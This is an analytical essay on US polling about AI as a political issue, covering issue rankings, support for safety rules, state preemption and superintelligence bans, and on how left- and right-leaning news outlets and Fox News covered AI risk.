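A gap of zero between two issues' scores means that each has a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. Conversely, if an issue wins a share *p* of its contests with another, the gap between their scores is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), known as the log-odds. The software looks for the set of scores that best fits all the respondents' choices.

Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic data scientist David Shor, gave two such results in its 2024 report. The cost of living beat student debt for 94% of people and beat immigration for 69%. The gaps are:

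- cost of living over student debt: ln(0.94 / 0.06) = 2.75
- cost of living over immigration: ln(0.69 / 0.31) = 0.80

Immigration must therefore be 2.75 − 0.80 = 1.95 above student debt. Putting 1.95 into the first formula gives 0.88, so we can estimate, without asking anyone to compare the two, that about 88% of people would rank immigration above student debt.

The shortcut assumes that one set of scores fits everybody reasonably well. It fails in this invented example. Suppose the cost of living beats student debt 94% of the time in both halves of the electorate, but immigration beats the cost of living 60% of the time in one half and only 2% in the other. The average is 31%, which matches the real result. Immigration would then beat student debt 96% of the time in the first half and 24% in the second, or about 60% overall, instead of the 88% the shortcut gives. A pollster can reduce the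 problem by computing separate scores for different groups.

An average score is therefore least trustworthy for issues that divide people sharply, such as immigration or abortion. It's probably more trustworthy for AI, because Republicans and Democrats held similar views on it in 2025.

The ranking that put AI 29th of 39 comes from Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck published in March 2026. The slide with the ranking has no survey date, but the dated surveys in the deck ran from December 8, 2025, to March 11, 2026, so the ranking most likely describes the winter of 2025–26 rather than 2024 or most of 2025. The claim that AI gained importance more than any other issue "in the last year" does cover part of 2025, and it is the best sign in these surveys that AI was gaining ground then.

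A second set of slides from the same month, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), describes AI as 30th of 40 issues and "below average in importance". Ten issues ranked below AI in both versions, and the list had grown by one, so AI had not fallen. These slides also give the wording of the question, which asks which issue is "the most important facing America today".

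Blue Rose did not publish AI's score or its rank a year earlier in either set of slides. Without the scores, readers can't tell how far apart the issues were. If a dozen issues in the lower half have nearly equal scores, a small rise in one of them can move it past several others, while the same rise near the top would not change the ranking. The rank also depends on how the list divides issues. A list with separate entries for gas prices, child care and the general cost of living has more issues that could rank above AI than a list that combines them. The respondents came from online panels, and although the samples were large, with 8,559 people in one January survey, a large sample does not correct for differences between people who join panels and other voters.

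### How so many people could worry and so few put AI first

Blue Rose ranked AI 29th and reported in the same slides that 79% of respondents in March 2026 were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses. These results are compatible because people can worry about any number of things at once.

Asking about AI by name also draws out worry that people might not otherwise express. When Blue Rose asked respondents about someone in their family losing a job in the next year, 52% were concerned. When it specified losing a job because of AI, 56% were. These answers are inconsistent, because losing a job to AI is only one way of losing a job. Naming a vivid cause seems to make the danger feel more real. Few people bring up AI themselves when asked an open-ended question.

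Pollsters who work on this usually point to competition from other issues. In TechYes' *Ai midterm elections data centers jobs* (2026), Alec Tyson of Ipsos says that "there's a certain amount of oxygen for the top issues" and that a new one needs an acute concern behind it to break through. The Argument's *Is caring about democracy a luxury belief?*, the political magazine's analysis of a voter survey, suggests that affordability may similarly be "crowding out" other subjects for young people. Only 17% of respondents under 30 listed immigration as a top issue, compared with 30% of those over 65, and 16% listed democracy, compared with 28%. If the magazine is right, this could also help explain why adults under 30 grew much more negative about AI without making it a political priority.

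Crowding out explains Gallup's results well. I doubt that it explains the MaxDiff result, or at least not all of it. <br>

In a MaxDiff survey, many of the sets that include AI contain neither inflation nor immigration, so AI doesn't always have to compete with the biggest issues. It still ranked 29th of 39 in Blue Rose's survey. MaxDiff and Gallup's question can give different results. If every voter ranked AI twelfth, nobody would name it to Gallup, but MaxDiff would place it well up the list. If 5% of voters ranked it first and everyone else ranked it last, Gallup would record 5% and MaxDiff would place it at or near the bottom. Gallup's actual figure of 1% or less, together with the Blue Rose ranking, suggests that very few Americans put AI first and that most also put it behind a good number of middling issues.

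Blue Rose and Gallup both asked about the country "today", which probably lowered AI's ranking in both polls. In the heading for its job-loss results, Blue Rose says voters are concerned "even if they don't see it as an immediate threat".

Blue Rose also offers a different explanation. It says voters see AI and the cost of living as parts of one rigged economy, in which AI is the elite's new tool. On this view AI's rank understates its importance, because a person who fears that AI will push down wages may pick "jobs" or "cost of living" when those are options. This is plausible, but the slides contain no test of it, and the idea suits a firm that is recommending populist economic messages to Democrats. A simple test would be to ask people who pick "jobs" what threatens jobs and count how many mention AI.

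### Did AI outrank abortion and guns?

The technology site Gizmodo drew a much more dramatic conclusion from the Blue Rose slides. In the subheading of *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, Gizmodo calls AI a bigger election issue for voters than guns, climate change or abortion. The article does report that AI ranked 29th of 39, and adds that it had also overtaken child care and gas prices.

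The claim may accurately describe Blue Rose's ranking, but it gives the wrong impression of AI's standing, because all of those issues were among the bottom ten. A reader who thinks of abortion and guns as major issues in American politics will assume that AI ranked near the top, when it was actually near the bottom.

Other surveys support parts of the claim:

| Issue | Gallup, October 2024 | Gallup, April 2026 | Echelon, June 2026: biggest issue | Echelon, June 2026: biggest or second biggest |
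| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI (technology in Gallup's polls) | under 0.5% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Abortion | 4% | under 0.5% | 2% | 2% |
| Guns | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Environment and climate | 2% | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| Cost of living | 14% | 11% | 29% | 46% |

AI ranked ahead of abortion and guns in Echelon's combined choices, by about 40 people to 20, but abortion ranked ahead of AI as a first choice. The environment ranked ahead of AI on the combined measure, and 12% of adults named the environment or climate change in AP-NORC's December 2025 poll, so the claim looks weakest on climate. However, "environment and climate change" is a broader label than climate change alone, which may explain some of the disagreement with Blue Rose.

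The table also suggests that AI passed abortion largely because abortion fell. AP-NORC found an even steeper drop, from 16% of adults naming abortion or women's rights in December 2024 to 4% a year later. The 2024 campaign had kept abortion in the news until the election. *Voters Say*, a summary of polling by the conservative group America's New Majority Project, reports that gun control also lost importance after 2024. Blue Rose's finding that AI rose faster than any other issue suggests that more voters did come to care about AI, but it could have overtaken both issues even if they hadn't.

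The comparison with gas prices may not have held for long. Mentions of fuel prices in Gallup's polls rose from under 0.5% in February 2026 to 3% in April, three times the share for technology.

The ranking does not support Gizmodo's claim that AI had surpassed these issues "for most voters". A higher average score does not prove that a majority ranks one issue above another, particularly when the other issue is abortion, which some voters care about intensely and others hardly at all. Blue Rose's question asked how important issues were to the country and did not mention elections, so the results do not show whether AI decided anyone's vote.

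### Rank in 2026

AI's position barely changed in Gallup's polls during 2026. The share of respondents naming the technology category was below 0.5% in January, February and March and 1% in April. It was below 0.5% in the next three polls and 1% in the two after that. The category also reached 1% twice in a row in the spring of 2024 and then disappeared for months, so the last two results might not be the start of a rise. In the latest of these polls, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 10% immigration and 7% war in the Middle East.

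Echelon's polls can't show a trend across the whole period because they did not offer AI as a choice in 2025 or January 2026. The list still had 16 issues in Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), so later surveys can measure change from the 4% in June. Before the midterm elections, Tyson said that AI and data centers were not at the top of people's minds, "at least not yet".

Voters' opinions of AI changed much more than its rank among their concerns. In December 2025, 42% of voters surveyed by Echelon thought AI would be more helpful than harmful for humanity, and 33% thought the opposite. By June 2026, 43% expected more harm and 36% more help, but only 1% of the same voters called AI the biggest issue facing the country.

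## What did voters want done about AI, and how much did the wording matter?

Most Americans in both parties wanted safety rules for AI, even if the rules slowed its development, and polls found this regardless of who paid for them. Support for a specific bill, for state AI laws or for a ban on more powerful systems depended much more on how the question was worded. Two polls in the summer of 2024 found 59% and 28% support for SB 1047 among Californians.

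### Safety rules and slower development

Almost everyone likes safety, so a useful question about safety rules has to mention their possible drawbacks. Gallup asked such a question in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank concerned with American technological leadership. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans.

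Other pollsters offered similar choices. An Axios Harris poll asked whether companies should get AI right or rush it and risk mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that campaigns for regulation, asked about slowing AI down or speeding it up, according to TIME. The public affairs firm Narrative Strategies (2026) included a reason for each option, saying that moving quickly would let the country "lead the world and secure its benefits" and that moving carefully would let it manage the risks.

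| Poll | More caution | More speed | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIPI, by mid-2024 | 82% | 8% | about 10% |
| Gallup with SCSP, 2025 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | 77% | 23% | none |
| Narrative Strategies, June 2026 | 68% | 25% | 7% |

The Axios Harris results add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't say they were unsure. Some probably chose speed because they had to pick something, which would help explain why speed got 23% in that poll and 9% in Gallup's. Caution got its lowest support in the Narrative Strategies poll, which gave people a good reason to hurry, but that poll was also taken later and used a different kind of sample. Even there, 62% of Republicans chose caution.

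Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, and 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. It did not ask which rules people wanted to keep.

For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults from opt-in panels whether AI should have to pass tests before anyone uses it to decide who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. Respondents first read five arguments for this requirement and five against it. Afterward, 79% favored it, including 84% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents.

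A majority found each of the ten arguments convincing. In the first pair, 83% found the case for testing convincing and 60% found the case against it convincing, so at least 43% must have found both convincing. People can reasonably see merit on both sides, but survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them (agreement bias). A campaign group that had shown people only the opposing argument could have announced that most Americans want the government to step in only after something has gone wrong.

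### Trust in the regulator

Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI in 2025, but Republicans were more likely to trust the United States to regulate it effectively. In a March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults, Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had this trust. Overall, 44% of adults had at least some trust and 47% had little or none. More Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively (54%) than trusted their own country.

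Trump had been back in office for two months, so many Democrats were probably judging his administration rather than federal regulation in general. A Democrat could want strict rules but doubt that this administration would write them, and might therefore want states to keep their own AI laws.

### Three questions about one California bill

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,000 Californians about the bill on July 9 (*SB 1047 Survey*, 2024). A month later, Rosenblatt asked 1,005 likely voters about it for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill (*California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, 2024). After critics objected to AIPI's earlier polls, it wrote a third version in September with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of AI regulation (*2.5x More Voters Support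 SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*).

| | AIPI, July | Chamber, August | AIPI and Ball, September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the bill does | Requires safety tests; makes developers liable for catastrophes if they skipped "appropriate precautions" | Creates a state agency; could fine small startups "tens of millions of dollars" | Requires safety protocols and audits; creates a state board; lets the attorney general sue |
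| Case for it | AI could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | AI could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Case against it | Red tape, harm to small developers, companies leaving | Companies leaving with jobs and investment | Harm to open-source AI, more power for a few companies |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |
| Neutral or not sure | 22% | 26% | about 13% |

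The July and August polls differ by 31 points on support. AIPI found supporters ahead by 39 points, while the Chamber found them behind by 18, a 57-point difference in margin. Sampling error could explain a gap of about 6 points in support, since √(5.2² + 3.1²) ≈ 6. In August, AI Policy Institute's *Poll* found 65% in favor, so Californians had not turned against the bill in the meantime.

Most of the gap must come from the Chamber's preamble, which gave only reasons to oppose the bill. A one-sided preamble is especially influential when people have never heard of a bill, because they can judge only the description they have just read. This one was also misleading, since the bill applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on training a model, which rules out nearly every small startup, as The American Prospect pointed out. The Chamber replied that it had taken its wording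 from the bill's language on penalties. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". Strictly speaking, the poll was a real survey with a loaded question rather than a push poll, which is a campaign message disguised as a survey.

AIPI's July wording also favored the bill, since few people will defend a developer who causes a catastrophe after skipping precautions. But AIPI's majority didn't depend on that wording. Support did not fall when Ball helped write a new version of the question, which mentioned a state regulator and lawsuits and put the opponents' case first.

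The majority was soft, though. In the July poll, 59% of respondents supported the bill, but when the same people were asked about the next steps, 52% thought Newsom should sign it and only 47% thought their legislators should vote for it. In September, the lead narrowed to 48% against 33% after respondents read which public figures supported and opposed the bill. Many respondents were probably forming an opinion as they answered.

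Familiar-sounding proposals can have the same problem. In a discussion published with Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, the editor Jerusalem Demsas gave the example of responding to AI with a universal basic income. People who say they support one may be imagining $15,000 or $50,000. Demsas concluded that "the formation of public opinion on AI is literally happening in real time".

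### State laws

In 2025 the dispute shifted to preemption, and the polls contradicted each other again. *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted for the technology industry lobby group TechNet, found that 71% of registered voters favored a single national AI policy. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll for the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, overlapped with it by a day and found that 52% of likely voters wanted states to be allowed their own laws.

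The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, worked with YouGov on its *Poll*, which asked about a plan to put preemption into a military spending bill. YouGov also asked 14,928 adults its own question, *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025). The figures below for that question assume that YouGov listed the answers in its usual order, from strong support to not sure.

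| Poll, November 2025 | Choice | For state laws | Against | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TechNet | 50 states "mandating their own development policies", or one national policy | 29% | 71% | not offered |
| Demand Progress | Allow states to make their own AI laws, or don't | 52% | 35% | 12% |
| Institute for Family Studies | Oppose or support using a military spending bill to block state regulation | 57% | 19% | 24% |
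| YouGov | Oppose or support the federal government blocking state AI laws | 36% | 34% | 30% |

TechNet did not offer "don't know" as an answer to this question, though between 11% and 22% of respondents had no opinion on most of its other questions about AI policy. It had also just asked the same people how worried they were about China winning the AI race, and whether a national standard would help American companies compete. After about a dozen more questions, nearly all of which made the case for national rules, TechNet asked again, and support rose from 71% to 75%. In June, TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) had found a rise from 71% to 76% using the same approach. These gains are small given how many arguments respondents heard. People who have already picked a side may be harder to persuade than people hearing about a bill for the first time.

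The phrase "fifty states" also makes state regulation sound chaotic, while the alternative sounds like a finished national policy. In 2025, however, Congress had not yet agreed on national laws when it was considering whether to block state ones. TechNet's own respondents didn't seem to want to exclude states entirely, since 70% in the November poll agreed that national standards could still let states deal with their own residents' concerns.

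Opponents of preemption also used wording that favored their side. The phrase "military spending bill" invites people to object to how preemption would be passed as well as to preemption itself. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 68% of Republicans were against blocking state laws, but the statement they were given said that doing so could weaken protections for children. Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025), which didn't give that reason, found that only 44% of Trump voters were opposed and 33% were unsure. Among Harris voters, 65% were opposed.

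In a Demand Progress poll, the side Republicans took depended on the question. They supported allowing states their own AI laws by 47% to 41%, but when the choice was between one national standard and a federal minimum that states could add to, they preferred the single standard by 46% to 38%. Democrats favored the states on both questions. On the plain question, 57% of Democrats sided with the states, compared with 70% when the pollster said that Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill and asked what Democratic leaders should do.

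A later poll helps to reconcile these results because it offered a middle position. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) found that 50% of likely voters wanted states to be able to regulate AI, but only until there is a federal law. Another 20% wanted states to keep that power permanently, 16% wanted to take it away, and 14% were unsure. The institute added the 50% to the 20% and reported that 70% wanted states to keep some authority. TechNet could just as accurately add the 50% to the 16% and report that 66% would let national rules take over once Congress acts. Most voters seem to prefer national rules but don't want states to wait for them.

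That also fits the California polls of 2024. In the Chamber's survey, 51% thought AI policy was best made at the federal level and 25% preferred the state. When AIPI and Ball specified that Congress might do nothing, 47% wanted California to take the lead and 34% wanted to leave it to the federal government.

### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the October 2025 call for a prohibition, surveyed 2,000 adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). After explaining what "superhuman AI" meant, it found that 64% thought nobody should develop such AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

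Someone who thinks proof of safety is impossible and someone who expects it next year can both choose an answer worded with "until". The institute's results for "expert-level" AI separate the two positions, with 17% saying nobody should ever develop it and 40% wanting a halt until it is safe.

AIPI's June 2026 poll shows how much support for a ban depends on the alternative:

- 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it.
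- 63% chose a ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe, when the alternative was no regulation.
- 21% chose that ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

These answers can all be sincere. A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would give all of them except the last. But a campaigner for a ban could quote the 82% as the public's view of it, and an opponent could quote the 21%.

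The 82% was probably raised by agreement bias, and also because the statement didn't mention possible drawbacks of pausing AI, such as delaying a cancer drug or letting China catch up. The same probably applies to the 86% who agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Democrats and Republicans were within five points of each other on both statements, but a small gap is less impressive when so many people agree.

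AIPI ran a cleaner test on data centers, keeping the wording of the ban the same and changing only the alternative. Support for a ban on local data centers was 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative was data centers with safety rules and job protections.

### Do campaign groups manufacture consensus?

Critics accuse campaign groups of manufacturing a consensus by asking an easy question, getting a huge majority and presenting it to politicians as a public demand. AIPI's description of its mission makes the charge easy to believe. It said that the field lacked an organization "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it would fill the gap and press lawmakers to act.

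Groups can exaggerate their results further when they report them. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as Hardin reported. In the poll, 5% wanted superintelligence as quickly as possible, and Tegmark had evidently counted everyone else as opposed to a race, including about 31% who had not chosen to wait or to ban it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* then described the institute's open letter and poll as creating a "powerful consensus opinion". TechNet announced that 68% of voters thought state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI, but the question was about "national security standards", which few people would expect local authorities to set.

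The main reply is that support for rules is also high when the pollster has nothing to gain. Gallup found 80% support with a question that stated the tradeoff, and the Maryland researchers found 79% after giving people arguments against the rule. In 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reported that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities in both parties.

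AIPI also defends its polling by varying its questions. In June 2026 it asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. This offers limited reassurance, because AIPI wrote all eight questions and they covered different policies. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, defends its own survey in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026). Toscano and Stone tried to write neutral questions and found that 62% favored letting states regulate AI. They reported that several respondents had complained of a bias toward the industry, but a few complaints are weak evidence that a survey is fair.

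A Demand Progress poll offers better evidence on whether voters simply say yes to regulation in general, though it wasn't designed to test this. It asked voters whether they worried more that the government would regulate AI too much or too little, then asked the same about business in general. On AI, 68% feared too little regulation and 21% too much. On business, 44% feared too little and 45% too much. Among Republicans, 62% feared too little regulation of AI, while 61% feared too much regulation of business. Earlier questions about distrust of technology companies may have influenced the AI answers, but a general habit of saying yes to regulation can't explain a gap this large.

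The preference for caution over speed is therefore solid, and so is support in both parties for testing powerful AI before release. In AIPI's 2026 poll, 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported mandatory testing, and likely voters preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The choice between required and voluntary review is closer to the real policy dispute than a choice between standards and no regulation.

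Support is less certain for the details and within smaller groups. In the Maryland survey, 84% of adults under 35 favored required tests, but in AIPI's survey only 50% of voters that age preferred required review to voluntary review. Support for international agreements also varied between surveys. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found that at least two-thirds of both parties supported treaties on large-scale AI in nearly all the competitive states and districts it surveyed. When AIPI asked about coordinating safety standards with allies, 49% of Republicans favored it.

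## How did newspapers, news sites and cable channels cover AI risk?

Between 2022 and late 2024, American news sites wrote more about AI's economic, social and environmental harms than about any other kind. They wrote much less about extinction, despite frequent complaints about apocalyptic coverage. Right-leaning sites often described AI as a tool for censoring or misrepresenting conservatives, and Fox News linked AI risk to China and the left. The best study of written news includes few articles from right-leaning outlets, and there is even less evidence about television.

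### Sorting the articles

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) compared English-language online articles from the United States and five other countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched a database of world news for 40 terms, most of them common phrases from *New York Times* articles about AI. The terms ranged from "ChatGPT" and "deepfake" to "virtual reality" and "weapons system", so some of the articles they found probably had little to do with AI.

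The search produced 921,057 links. The researchers kept only those from a list of established news sites, which left 178,172, and managed to download 31,252 articles. The rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then read the articles in three steps:

1. It decided whether each article described any effect of an AI system, good or bad, and found 20,935 that did.
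2. It summarized each harmful effect in a sentence, which produced 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles.
3. It assigned each harm to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks, or to "other".

To check the first and third steps, the researchers labeled 300 random items themselves each time and compared their labels with GPT-4o's. They scored the model with a measure called F1, which combines precision (how many of the items it flagged belonged there) with recall (how many of the items that belonged there it flagged):

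F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4o's average F1 score was 0.82 on the first step and 0.90 on the third. A model would score 0.82 if it flagged 50 articles, 45 of them correctly, and missed another 15, which would give it a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.75. For the second step, the researchers read 50 articles alongside their summaries and found problems with two.

That is accurate enough to compare broad categories across thousands of articles. The accuracy is less certain for right-leaning sites, which supplied under 4% of the articles from all six countries, so a random check of 300 harms would include only a dozen or so from them. Their articles may also have been harder to classify. GPT-4o had to pick one category for each harm, but software that hides conservative opinions could count as misuse, which includes automated censorship, or as discrimination,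 which includes misrepresentation of a group.

### What left- and right-leaning sites emphasized

The US part of the sample has 7,983 articles from 69 sites. The paper also gives the number as 7,893, but the country totals add up only with the larger figure. Allaham and colleagues grouped the sites by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The table shows the share of articles that mentioned each kind of harm. The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can mention several kinds.

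| Harm | Left-leaning sites | Right-leaning sites | All US sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic, social and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% | 37.4% |
| Misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% | 20.2% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% | 19.5% |

Besides job loss, the first row includes inequality, the devaluation of creative work, races between companies, weak regulation and the electricity that data centers use. The study therefore can't show how much of the news was about jobs.

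"Misuse" is also a broad category, covering everything from scams, cyberattacks and weapons to propaganda and censorship. The partisan sites often wrote about propaganda and censorship, and many of their stories about misuse were about AI helping the other side persuade people. Right-leaning sites warned that the government would use AI to "push a leftist agenda", and that chatbots favored outlets such as NPR and *The Washington Post*. Left-leaning sites warned that AI could promote far-right views on social media and help people spread false claims of voter fraud. Very few articles on the partisan sites were about terrorists getting advice on biological weapons.

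The two sides also disagreed about who suffers from bias, much as Trump and Colorado's legislators did. Right-leaning sites complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the Founding Fathers as people of color, and that ChatGPT might be slanted against conservatives because its training data included Wikipedia. Left-leaning sites reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of color, and on the wrongful arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant after facial recognition software matched her to a carjacking suspect. The higher figure for right-leaning sites therefore doesn't mean that they wrote more about discrimination against minorities.

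About 20% of US articles mentioned a problem with the safety or reliability of AI systems themselves. According to Allaham and colleagues, right-leaning sites tended to write about extinction and loss of control in these articles, with phrases such as "annihilat[ing] humankind". Left-leaning sites tended to write about systems that don't work properly, such as ChatGPT, whose safeguards "can be easily broken". If real, this difference would suggest that fear of extinction had an audience on the right before the political fights of 2025. But the researchers support it only with examples, and their published figures don't show its size because they combine extinction with ordinary malfunctions.

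The least covered category was "human-computer interaction" (relying too much on AI or losing independence to it), which only 9.2% of US articles mentioned. Yet when Pew asked people in 2025 why they thought AI was risky, the most common answer was the erosion of human abilities and connections. People may have drawn that worry from their own lives or from other media. In this category, right-leaning sites wrote more about loneliness and the loss of human relationships, while left-leaning sites wrote about practical dangers such as doctors trusting AI without enough scrutiny.

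### The problem with the right-leaning sample

Right-leaning sites published about 460 of the US articles, or 5.8%. Five sites published 430 of these: Hot Air (130), NewsBusters (116), the Daily Caller (108), RedState (50) and the Patriot Post (26). Fox News' website could have contributed at most 26, if it was in the sample.

NewsBusters belongs to the Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative group that exists largely to accuse the media of liberal bias, so its articles about AI are very likely about bias too. Allaham and colleagues don't give results for individual sites, but their totals show how much difference NewsBusters could make. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of about 460 articles from right-leaning sites, or roughly 200. If all 116 NewsBusters articles mentioned misuse, only about 84 of the 347 articles from the other right-leaning sites did. That is 24%, a lower share than on the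 left-leaning sites. This extreme case is probably not what happened, but it shows how much the result could depend on a single group.

The difference on economic harm has a similar weakness. Sites rated "right-center" mentioned it in 40.2% of their articles, more than any other group, including the left. But *Forbes*, *Fortune* and Fox Business supplied over 90% of the right-center articles, and business publications naturally write about the economy. The low figure of 25.7% probably describes a few conservative commentary sites.

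Allaham and colleagues tested whether differences this large could be due to chance and found that very unlikely. But the test overstates how certain the result is, because it counts every article as a separate piece of evidence. Several posts on one blog about the same Gemini pictures, for example, are closer to a single piece of evidence.

The loss of paywalled articles affects the other groups more. The sample covers almost three years and includes 366 articles from the *New York Times* and 347 from Mashable, a technology and culture site. Newspapers that charge for their reporting may cover AI differently from sites that depend on clicks. Left-center outlets also dominated the North American sample in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), so the shortage of right-leaning articles isn't unique to this study.

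The sample also ends in October 2024, so it misses Amodei's warning about white-collar jobs, the fight over preemption and everything else in Trump's second term.

### Coverage before ChatGPT

In *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere studied articles from 2019 to 2021 and found that liberal-leaning outlets were more negative about AI than conservative-leaning ones. They attributed this mainly to liberal outlets' greater concern that AI would worsen social bias. British coverage was similarly divided. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Brennen, which found that right-leaning outlets there emphasized automation, investment and national security, while left-leaning ones emphasized discrimination and privacy.

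Bias had mainly been a concern of the left, but by 2024 conservative sites had their own version of it, and in the sample above they raised it more often than liberal sites did. This is probably because chatbots, unlike hiring algorithms or self-driving cars, answer political questions, so conservatives could now see AI disagree with them.

Yi and colleagues measured the tone of all AI coverage, but Allaham and colleagues compared only articles that mentioned a harm. If a site published a hundred positive articles about AI and one about censorship, the later study would include only the one about censorship. The two studies therefore don't show that conservative outlets had become more negative about AI than liberal ones.

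### Fox News

In *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, Hansen (2026) examined how Fox News had discussed AI risk since the release of ChatGPT. She found that the network presented AI risk mainly as a Chinese threat to the nation, as overreach by the left and as something for individuals to handle. She calls this combination a "red-techno scare", a new form of anti-communism.

Each of these framings of AI risk favors a different response. If China is the danger, the United States should build AI faster. If the left is the danger, the government should stop officials and companies from putting their politics into AI. If users are responsible for their own safety, they should learn to spot scams. None of these responses requires safety rules for AI developers, and Hansen argues that Fox's coverage affects which kinds of regulation seem legitimate.

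Examples of the second frame are easy to find. Fox Business' *Expert sounds the alarm over an 'ever greater threat' to conservative thought* describes an appearance in which Dan Schneider, a vice president at the MRC, accused "Big Tech oligarchs" of "trying to clean the Internet of our views". Allaham and colleagues quote a very similar phrase, about cleaning the internet of conservative thought, from the right-leaning websites in their sample. This suggests that television and the websites were partly repeating the same activists.

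Schneider returned to the subject on *Fox & Friends* on December 30, 2025. MRC Free Speech America (2025), his own organization, reported that he rejected predictions of mass layoffs and said AI was more likely to strengthen the job market, but that he called many AI systems "excellent at censoring conservatives". A poll that asked only whether he was worried about AI would not show that he was optimistic about its effect on jobs but pessimistic about its effect on speech.

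A Fox News AI newsletter from the summer of 2024 is an example of the third frame. It led with a television writer's view that the problem is "how you use it" and then covered a new tool against scams. But this kind of advice is common in consumer journalism, and few readers would see anything anti-communist in it.

Hansen uses discourse analysis, which means reading closely for recurring ways of describing a subject. This method is better at showing that a pattern exists than at showing how common it is. The study covers only one network, so it can't show whether CNN talked about China any less. Hansen says that she approaches the material with a view about what AI should be for. Her three frames are useful even to someone who doubts her larger claim that they are part of an attempt to "reconstruct capitalism".

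Fox also carried warnings that don't fit these frames. In July 2023, a Fox News page promoted a special on AI's dangers called "Terminator Effect" and listed an interview with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement on extinction. CaMP Anthropology's *American Paranoia* (2024) argues that Fox and the *New York Times* wrote about AI in much the same way. It borrows the idea of a "paranoid style" from the historian Richard Hofstadter, who used it in 1964 to describe the American right, and finds that style in AI coverage regardless of an outlet's politics. Both accounts can be right if outlets shared a tone but disagreed about whom to blame.

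In 2026, Fox applied the first two frames to data centers. Media Matters' *Fox Business is framing local data center opposition as a threat* reported that the channel acknowledged local concerns about water and electricity bills, but increasingly described opponents as hostile to growth or aligned with China. Berger's *Fox personalities blame “far-left activists” and China for driving data center opposition* found similar claims on Fox News that July. Media Matters is a liberal watchdog that looks for faults in conservative media, so its selection of clips may exaggerate how uniform the coverage was. Its list of articles, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centers*, includes one about a split among right-wing media figures on the subject and another about a Fox Business anchor who apologized after a guest accused a project's opponents of taking Chinese money.

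### How much airtime AI got

There seems to be no published count of how much time CNN, Fox News and MSNBC gave to AI in 2024 and 2025. Earlier figures suggest that business channels covered it most. Researchers whose work appeared in the Columbia Journalism Review used an archive of television news and found that channels began running almost daily stories about chatbots in early 2023. CNBC ran the most, and CNN and Fox News mentioned ChatGPT more than MSNBC did.

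That interest had faded by April 2024, when The GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* reported that the company had largely disappeared from television coverage. OpenAI is only one company, and a report about deepfakes or layoffs might not mention it. But the timing fits Gallup's polls, in which views of AI had softened by that May.

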